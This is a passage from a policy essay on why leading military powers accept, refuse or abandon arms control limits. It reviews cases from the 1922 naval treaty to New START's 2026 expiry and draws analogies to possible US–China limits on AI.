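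In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to defend the United States with a dozen anti-missile sites. They were sure that American electronics and precision manufacturing would produce a far better system than the Soviet one. But the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, which covered two sites, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard then backed a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress was willing to pay for. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they regretted backing the limit and tried to get the United States a four-to-one advantage in sites. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equality and got it in the 1972 treaty, although the Pentagon kept its freedom to do research and secured a withdrawal clause.

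Maurer suggests that a rival may agree to a limit designed to hold it back because it misjudges the effects, or because its leader is politically weak and needs an agreement to show at home. The two sides may also gain in different areas. In 1922 the United States got a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Finally, each side may expect the future to favor it.

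Such agreements are fragile because their supporters expect to drop them when they stop helping. Maurer also notes the criticism that negotiations only ratify the existing balance. In AI, if both governments pursued advantage today, Washington would oppose a cap on compute, where it is furthest ahead, and Beijing would favour one. This would change if American voters or courts blocked new data centres while China kept building them. American officials would then, like Laird, have a lead that domestic politics prevented them from using, and they might find an equal ceiling attractive.

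### Closing the field to others

Two rivals may share an interest against everyone else. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits five states to have nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, explains that nobody could force the nuclear states to disarm or force the others to give up their right to build nuclear weapons. The rules had to be tolerable to both groups. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading, and each protected many non-nuclear countries, which could do without their own if they trusted their protector.

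The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is commonly described either as a grand bargain that most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a game-theoretic model in which the treaty works only if both accounts are partly true. Some governments will want the bomb whatever others do, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can manage it only if there are few such governments. That requires most countries to comply willingly, and they are more willing when they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours from building a bomb.

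Each superpower also needed the other's help. If Washington had restrained West Germany while Moscow armed its own allies, Washington's efforts would have benefited its enemy. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a set of scholarly reviews, Julia Macdonald explains that in the model the superpowers collude to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited in this way.

The leaders gave something up under the treaty, which forbids nuclear states to hand weapons over to anyone. In the 1950s the United States had begun to share nuclear technology with its NATO allies and to station nuclear missiles on their territory, partly to strengthen the alliance. Coe and Vaynman think that both superpowers came to accept the ban because allies that acquired the bomb became harder to manage, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same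 forum, is unconvinced. He thinks that Moscow worried mainly about Germany, and that both governments changed course because each could by then destroy the other.

It is also unclear whether collusion requires two leaders. *A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, finds that American non-proliferation policy became much stronger after the Cold War. During the Cold War, governments that refused to join could escape pressure from the superpowers, but they lost that chance when only one superpower remained. But a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system. One dominant power or two cooperating ones may be able to keep a field closed, while three competing powers may not.

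A comparable agreement on AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier systems while together denying the most dangerous capabilities to other states and to criminals. They would give up less than under any limit on themselves, so it is relatively easy to imagine both governments accepting it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty set no ceiling on the American and Soviet arsenals, which kept growing after both countries signed it in 1968. An AI agreement of the same type would not change the race between the United States and China or reduce any danger from their own systems.

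### A danger that a lead does not remove

The idea that a stronger state may still need its rival's restraint comes from the nuclear strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s. Maurer writes that Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and Hedley Bull argued that negotiated limits could keep the balance of terror stable. A country that adds large, accurate missiles gains a nominal advantage but also worsens the first-strike danger Jervis described.

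Nuti uses a similar idea to explain the turn in American policy. As long as Soviet weapons could not reach the United States, Washington could put missiles in Europe and share control of them at little risk to itself. Once Soviet weapons could reach it, preventing a war became more important than strengthening the alliance. The French general Pierre Gallois drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the United States to help its allies get their own bombs, which Nuti says was too risky for Washington to consider. The United States still had many more warheads than the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but this lead no longer kept American cities safe.

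Some critics of this view doubt that anyone can reliably sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones. Others believe nuclear weapons make a major war so unattractive that small adjustments to arsenals hardly matter. The argument for limiting AI can rest on different grounds, because a system that escapes its developer's control could cause a catastrophe even if no rival reacted to it.

An invented example shows how such a danger changes the choice. Suppose a leader values winning a race at 100, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. A shared limit that both sides keep is worth 60. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability *c*, and otherwise the leader has a 70% chance of winning, so racing is worth 70(1 − *c*). Without any risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 70 and the leader should refuse the limit. The two options are equal when 70(1 − *c*) = 60, or *c* = 1/7, so the leader does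 better with the limit once the risk exceeds about 14%.

A leader with a 90% chance of winning should accept the limit only at a higher level of risk. Racing is then worth 90(1 − *c*), so the limit is better only when the risk *c* exceeds one third. A higher chance of winning makes racing more valuable but doesn't change the value of the limit. Two governments could therefore agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about a treaty, because one is more confident of winning.

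These thresholds assume that a catastrophe is no worse than losing. Many people would reject that, since a country that loses a technological race usually survives. If a catastrophe counts as −100, racing with a 70% chance of winning is worth 70(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, and the threshold falls to about 6%.

| Leader's chance of winning | Risk above which the limit is better, if catastrophe counts as 0 | The same, if catastrophe counts as −100 |
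|---|---|---|
| 60% | any risk | any risk |
| 70% | 14% | 6% |
| 80% | 25% | 11% |
| 90% | 33% | 16% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% |

Much of the dispute over AI limits is about which column is closer to the truth. For any chance of winning between 70% and 90%, someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as an AI disaster will tolerate more than twice as much risk before accepting a limit.

Overconfidence can lead a leading power to reject a limit that would benefit it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the leader believes it has a 90% chance of winning when the true figure is 60%. If winning is worth 100 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, the leader values racing at 72 and turns down a limit worth 60, although racing is really worth only 48. Krauthammer was certain in 2001 that the United States could ignore Russian and Chinese missiles, a reminder that leaders and their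 advisers can make this kind of mistake.

A confident leader may still sign if the terms favour it. With a 90% chance of winning and a 20% risk, racing is worth 72 to the leader, so it would refuse a limit worth 60 but accept one worth 75. The follower has only a 10% chance of winning, so racing is worth 8 to it and it would gain from any limit worth more than that. The unilateralist may still doubt that a follower would honour such terms. If the leader sees a 20% chance that the other side will cheat and win, a limit worth 60 if honoured is worth 48 to it. For a leader with a 70% chance of winning, the level of risk above which the limit is better than racing then rises from 14% to 31%.

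In the example, confidence is an obstacle to accepting limits, whereas Ikenberry found that an enormous lead helped the United States to bind itself. The cases differ because the war was over in 1945 and the United States was bargaining over how to keep the lead it already had, while a government in the middle of a race would be giving up its chance to win. The example also treats the risk as fixed, although a leader with time to spare could perhaps reduce it by slowing down.

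### Whether treaties change what states do

All four explanations assume that agreements affect behaviour. States comply with most of the treaties they sign, which at first seems to support this assumption. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, and others in what critics call the managerial school, concluded that enforcement has little to do with this compliance. They attribute most violations to vague wording, weak administration or changes no government could control, and propose consultation and technical help as the remedy.

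*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the best-known objection, which is that if states mostly sign treaties that ask little of them, a high rate of compliance shows only that they choose treaties they can easily keep. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in two districts and finds that the orchestras make equally few mistakes, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

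They therefore measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. By that standard, many famous agreements are shallow. The second American–Soviet agreement on long-range weapons, for example, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They also report that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

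Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a tariff of 100%. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other punishes it by restoring its own for a time. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. They see the same pattern in real trade policy, where governments that agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s also made it much easier to retaliate against violators.

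The treaties at the end of the Cold War are the hardest cases for this objection. One of them cut the warheads it covered by about 40% but had no formal means of punishing violations. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that these treaties were deeper, but suspect the comparison is misleading because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built more weapons was disappearing. This argument is stronger for the treaties of the early 1990s than for the 1987 missile treaty, which Moscow signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

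The strongest replies concern the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives the case for the treaty. More than 190 countries have signed it, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Supporters say the treaty also gives governments information about their neighbours, which makes it safer for them not to build nuclear weapons.

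But these facts may reflect which countries chose to join rather than what the treaty did. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a country that never wanted the bomb will join gladly, and its good behaviour can then be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. A proper test would assign membership at random, which nobody can do. Coe and Vaynman instead examine how the superpowers treated states that stayed out or broke the rules. The reactions match their model's predictions, and the model implies that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. This result contradicts earlier studies, but it is consistent with the view of Downs and colleagues that enforcement matters.

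Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, also argues that such promises require even a government with no use for the bomb today to give up an option it may later want, because no government can predict its security needs decades ahead. A treaty that barely constrains a state when it signs can therefore become a serious constraint later. In AI, a cap set above anything a company plans to build next year could start to constrain it within a few years if the parties did not raise the cap.

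Most of this evidence concerns countries that gave up a weapon they did not have, so it is less informative about leaders, who sacrificed little in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a deep limit on AI leaders, the obvious punishment for cheating is for the other side to resume racing. A similar threat works in the tariff example because the cheater goes on trading for years and keeps suffering the consequences of its violation. The threat of a renewed race would not deter a government that expected one secret advance to settle the contest before its rival could respond.

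## What leading military powers accepted, refused and abandoned

If unilateralists are right, a leading power that accepts a limit can expect to regret it, because its rivals will cheat or catch up. Advocates of self-binding expect that leaders will sometimes accept burdensome limits and end up safer or richer. Seven cases from the past century help to test these views: battleships, atomic energy, germ weapons, missile defence, missiles in Europe, nuclear tests and long-range nuclear forces. The United States took part in all of them, usually as the leader or as one of two near equals.

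### Battleships in 1922

Britain had the world's largest navy in 1921, but the United States was building a fleet that would overtake it. At a conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The resulting treaty limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of these ships, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to build any new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years.

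Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain gave up a naval supremacy it had held for more than a century, and the United States passed up its chance to take Britain's place. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build and foreigners could watch the shipyards. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage even though its delegates were asking for 70%.

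The US Senate approved the Washington Naval Treaty by 74 votes to 1. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the main naval powers began competing to build them and had to negotiate again in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the lower limit set for their country. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

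Congress did not authorise a fleet of the full size the treaty permitted until 1934, so for most of this period its limits on spending restricted the US navy more than the treaty did. This counts against the unilateralist view that the treaty left the United States underprepared for war with Japan.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onward, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

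The two sides could not agree on the order of these steps. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bomb first, destroy all existing bombs within three months and work out controls afterwards, which meant the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. President Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly.

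The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, five days after Soviet physicists started their first reactor. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier draft, thought the veto clause would ruin its chances. Stalin had ordered a crash programme soon after Hiroshima, so he might have refused a softer plan too. Either way, the United States was willing to give up its advantage only at the end of the process, and the Soviet Union would not halt its own programme first.

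American officials also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949, four years after the United States.

### Germ weapons and missile defence under Nixon

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need them to deter anyone. But they could give a poor country a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from making them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the renunciation into a legal duty, and the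 Senate approved it by 90 votes to none.

The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union enlarged its secret programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Krauthammer's argument about police states fits this case well. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme, because its nuclear forces still deterred a Soviet germ attack. The same cheating would have done far more damage if the forbidden weapon had been decisive.

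The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in the same year, limited missile defences, which many American officials did want. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow. Laird and Packard had recognised that Congress might never pay for the system the United States gave up. Congress moved to shut the one American site in 1975, almost as soon as it was fully operational.

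Each side checked the other with satellites, which both promised not to obstruct. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty and kept protesting. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. This partly answers Iklé's question about what happens after detection, although Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably mattered more than American pressure.

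By 2001 Russia was much weaker, and President Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Moscow's immediate response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was mild, as Krauthammer had expected. But the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove all land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to American missile defence.

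Twenty years after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half of the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty would still have forbidden them, because they are meant to protect the whole country.

### Missiles in Europe

The Soviet Union had more of the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. In return, the United States removed missiles from West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons.

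At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan would not accept limits on a technology in which he expected the United States to lead. Agreement on the European missiles became possible after Gorbachev stopped tying it to missile defence.

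Verification was unusually strict for its time, with inspectors at missile bases and outside one missile plant in each country. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes Reagan's advisers arguing in September 1987 about how much inspection to demand, because they could not tell whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States left mainly because Russia had violated it, but also because China had never joined. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned more than 90% of China's land-based missiles if China had been a member. After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy missiles it had banned unless the United States did so first. Russia dropped that promise in August 2025.

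### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty looks like a limit that the leading nuclear power should welcome. The United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and China 45, so a ban would have preserved a large American advantage in knowledge. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was developing computer simulations and laboratory experiments to replace it. The treaty also provided for a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories.

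The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that the country might one day need to test old warheads, and that other states could hide very small explosions. President Clinton had promised about $4.5 billion a year to maintain the arsenal without testing, but this did not win over Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with a long record of supporting arms control. Partisanship further reduced the treaty's chances. The Republican leadership scheduled the vote at short notice, when Clinton did not have the votes and could not get a postponement.

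The dispute about small explosions continues. The United States accuses China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons, a hundred times larger, though it often detects smaller ones. In October 2026 the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

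A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russian tests, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). By refusing the treaty, the United States kept the option of testing, but China would gain more from a return to testing because it has far less test data.

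### New START and its expiry

The United States and Russia were close to equal when they negotiated New START. The treaty capped warheads and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Washington gave up nuclear capacity to meet these limits. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that the United States kept one warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles, although they can carry more. It also left 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers without nuclear weapons and closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each missile submarine. Reopening those tubes on all 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles.

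New START began to fail well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin justified Russia's 2023 suspension by saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, though he promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep them for another year after the treaty ended. The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* notes that Trump wanted China in a new pact, which Beijing rejected. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than half a century.

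American officials gave two reasons for letting the treaty expire. Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to The Straits Times' *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty*. The other reason was that the treaty did not limit China's growing arsenal. Equal ceilings for the United States and Russia made sense when only those two countries had large arsenals, but the United States now wants to be able to deter both Russia and China. Unilateralists and supporters of arms control can both cite this case as evidence for their view. Russia had stopped allowing inspections, but the United States also turned down an offer to keep the ceilings when neither side seemed to be exceeding them by much, if at all.

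### What the three powers have done since February 2026

The Russian foreign ministry first said that Russia was no longer bound by the limits. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov reversed this on 11 February, promising that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did. Without inspections, each side has to judge the other's compliance from satellites and other intelligence.

The evidence on American compliance is mixed. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Il Giornale said only that the navy could do this, and that the air force was ready to add warheads and restore its bombers if asked. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told Russian state media that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it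 was ready to use its reserve (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). State media would have had good reason to publicise an American build-up if Moscow had seen one.

Few talks took place. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) was reporting that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). American and Chinese officials met quietly during the year to discuss the alleged Chinese test. CNN reported that China had offered mutual visits to nuclear laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine.

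On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen, China. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point agreement. In one point, the leaders repeat the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text contains no ceiling, no timetable and no plan to negotiate one. In another point, they stress "state consent" and warn the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. All three governments thus share Krauthammer's dislike of foreign officials with power over them, which would make it hard to create a strong international inspectorate in any field.

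That morning Trump had told Fox News that China's condition for stopping its build-up was a US cut of 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also reports his remark that a country needs only about ten. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* gives estimates of more than 5,000 warheads for the United States and more than 600 for China. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about five times as many as China. Even so, Trump told reporters, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

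China has long said that it will accept limits only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi left that condition out of the statement that Chinese media published before the meeting. But Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still holds to this condition, and a host's omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a channel for crises, but neither would limit any weapon.

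The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests a limit that China might tolerate. The United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to reach that number even if it fills all of its launchers, so the limit would require little change from China and would be a shallow commitment by the standard of Downs and colleagues. It could still matter to the United States, which fears what China will build later.

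*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial in the Arms Control Association's magazine, proposes a freeze in which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree not to enlarge their nuclear forces. This would keep China far behind the United States and Russia, and Beijing has never accepted such terms.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

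| Case | Who led | What the leader would give up | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain in ships, the United States in capacity to build them | Sole first place | Visible shipyards, reported dimensions | Accepted; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Its monopoly, in the last stage | International ownership and inspection | Leader offered it; Soviet Union refused |
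| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | No clear leader | For the United States, a weapon of little use | None | Accepted; Soviet Union cheated |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet Union in deployment, United States in technology | A nationwide defence | Satellites | Accepted; United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union in numbers | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones | Satellites, intrusive inspection | Accepted; United States left in 2019 after Russian violation |
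| Test ban, 1996–99 | United States in test data | The option to test again | Worldwide monitoring network | President signed; Senate refused |
| New START, 2010 | United States and Russia roughly level | Some deployed warheads and launchers | Satellites, inspections, data exchange | Accepted; expired in 2026 |

Low military value explains the biological weapons case almost completely. It also partly explains the ABM Treaty, because the interceptors of 1972 might not have worked well. It does not explain the limits on battleships, which were the main measure of naval power in 1922, or the Soviet Union's agreement to give up modern missiles in 1987. Conversely, the United States had no plans to test nuclear weapons when the Senate considered the test ban, but senators would not give up the option because they were weighing what the country might need decades later.

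The low cost of verification does not explain well why states join agreements either. States joined the Biological Weapons Convention although it had no verification, and the INF Treaty required expensive and intrusive inspections. Verification seems to matter more for how an agreement ends. Satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar early enough for the dispute to be settled. Nobody could prove the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme until people who had worked in it described it.

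Leading states like limits that preserve their rank, and states behind them dislike those limits for the same reason. Japan accepted a lower rank in 1922 and rejected it twelve years later. The Soviet Union refused in 1946 to stop while the United States was ahead, and China takes a similar position today. Even a leader can refuse such terms, as the US Senate did when it rejected a test ban that would have protected an American lead.

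Rough parity between rivals best fits the cases in which leading military powers accepted limits. The United States and Britain accepted equal naval tonnage when neither could expect to win a shipbuilding race cheaply. Washington and Moscow signed the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START when their overall nuclear forces were close to equal, even if one side was ahead in a particular weapon. Equality also gives negotiators an obvious number to agree on.

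Changes in the balance of power help explain why the agreements ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia was weak, and it lost interest in the other two partly because China, which was not bound by them, had grown strong. An agreement between two leading powers can therefore break down when a third power rises.

Neither position fits this record well. Unilateralists were right that closed governments cheat, as the Soviet Union did on germ weapons and Russia did on missiles. But they were wrong to expect that a leader would never gain from accepting a limit, since the INF Treaty removed more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones. Advocates of self-binding can point to only one large sacrifice by a leader who was clearly ahead. Gorbachev made it in 1987, when the Soviet Union was in economic trouble. None of the seven leaders gave up a decisive military advantage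 to reduce a shared danger.

### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are very few for comparing four explanations. If all four were unrelated to the outcomes and each was present at random in half of the cases, a given explanation would still match at least six of the seven outcomes about 6% of the time, and at least one of the four would do so about 23% of the time. Parity matches six outcomes if the test ban counts as a case without parity. But Russia had as many warheads as the United States in 1999, and if that counts as parity, the explanation matches only five.

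The cases also influenced one another, because American and Soviet officials learned from each agreement how to write the next. Most of the cases involve those two countries. China did not sign a limit on its own nuclear arsenal in any of them. Private companies made many of the weapons, but unlike with commercial AI, governments were the customers and could stop buying.

The list leaves out limits that nobody seriously tried to negotiate, which are easy to overlook because they left no treaty. In 1972 the United States was ahead in putting several separately aimed warheads on one missile. That year's agreements did not restrict this, and the Soviet Union began deploying such missiles a few years later. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the technology ended up threatening American missile silos. By keeping its freedom to deploy it, the United States had helped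 start a race that made it less safe. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences earlier.

Vaynman's much larger collection contains about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including multilateral treaties, demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers. By her figures, there has been less than one agreement a year, and only slightly more agreements than wars between states, so even the successes in the table are unusual. Many of the 225 agreements did not cap a leading power's strongest weapons, however, so far fewer would help to predict American or Chinese behaviour.

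### Why hawkish presidents pay less for a treaty

A leader who wants a limit may still fail to get it through the legislature. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) finds that doves have to offer more than hawks in return for the same support for arms control treaties, though they do not necessarily fail more often. The paper tests the Nixon example against these treaties: many Americans believe that only a hawk can make peace with an enemy, because Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, was able to visit China in 1972.

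Hawkish presidents have an advantage in winning Senate support for treaties because most senators cannot judge a complicated treaty themselves, so they consider who is recommending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible treaties are good for the country. A hawk and a dove would each sign 90% of the good ones, but the hawk would sign only 10% of the bad ones, while the dove would sign 60%. A treaty signed by the hawk then has a 90% chance of being good, compared with 60% for one signed by the dove. A senator who wants to be 75% sure will support the hawk's treaty and reject the dove's, even if the texts are identical.

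A dove can make up the difference by winning the endorsement of legislators who understand weapons and whom other senators trust. Those legislators ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium. They develop the argument in a formal model, then compare pairs of major treaties from the Cold War and after.

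The voting record is broadly consistent with it. The Senate approved Nixon's ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on warheads by 95 to 0. To win approval for New START, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the factories and laboratories that maintain nuclear warheads, but 26 senators still voted against the treaty. Jimmy Carter faced similar demands for defence spending in 1979, when he sought Senate approval for a treaty on long-range weapons. He shelved the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

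These votes differed in other ways, though. The Senate became far more partisan after the 1970s. Bush's treaty was only a few hundred words long and added no inspections, so senators had little to object to. Nixon also had to back funding for a new submarine and a new bomber to win Defense Secretary Laird's support. Clinton's failure in 1999 shows that extra spending does not help if the trusted legislators remain unconvinced.

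The presidents who could get a treaty approved with the fewest domestic concessions are often the least interested in negotiating one. These concessions can also undo part of the treaty's benefit, since they fund related weapons that the treaty does not limit. In AI, a president with a reputation for caution might have to promise more military AI or more chip factories to win votes for a cap on training, while a president known for opposing regulation could probably offer less.

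### Political upheaval as an opening

Vaynman asks why rivals sometimes agree to limits, and why some agreements involve intrusive inspection while others rely on little more than self-reporting. She argues that agreements become more likely when domestic politics in the other country makes its government harder to predict. She uses "volatility" to mean domestic changes that could plausibly alter foreign policy, including new leaders, reshuffled cabinets and public unrest. She tests the argument with a quantitative analysis of her collection of agreements and with case studies, including the Cold War treaties, agreements between India and Pakistan, and agreements between Israel and Egypt.

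Volatility within a country can lead to a formal agreement in two ways. Countries that trust each other can restrain themselves informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. If one of them changes suddenly, the other becomes less sure of it and hedges by putting the arrangement in writing, with some exchange of information. Two countries that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing, but a change of leader creates some chance that the rival will comply, which may make an agreement with strict inspection worth the risk.

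An example shows why this does not require trust. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a country if its rival complies and −20 if the rival cheats unnoticed. Inspection lowers the agreement's value by 2 whether or not the rival cheats, but it catches cheating early, which reduces the loss from cheating from 20 to 4. If the country thinks there is a 90% chance of cheating, the agreement is worth −17 without inspection and −4.6 with it, so the country refuses both. If a new leader takes over and the estimate falls to 50%, the agreement is worth −5 without inspection and 1 with it. The inspected agreement has a positive value whenever the estimated chance of cheating is below 57%, so the country can benefit from accepting it even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to cheat than to comply.

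The INF Treaty fits this second path closely. Reagan's advisers did not know what to make of the new Soviet leaders. Vaynman found that in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were writing memos on Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, in which US officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. Each side had reason to think the other might be changing, and they agreed to unusually strict inspections.

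A single case like this proves little, because leaders and cabinets change so often that one can find some upheaval shortly before almost any agreement. A fair test has to include the many years in which politics was volatile and nobody signed anything, so her dataset matters more than individual cases. For example, Trump's return to office in 2025 made American policy much harder to predict, but New START expired a year later, ending the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. This does not refute Vaynman, who claims only that volatility makes agreements more likely on average.

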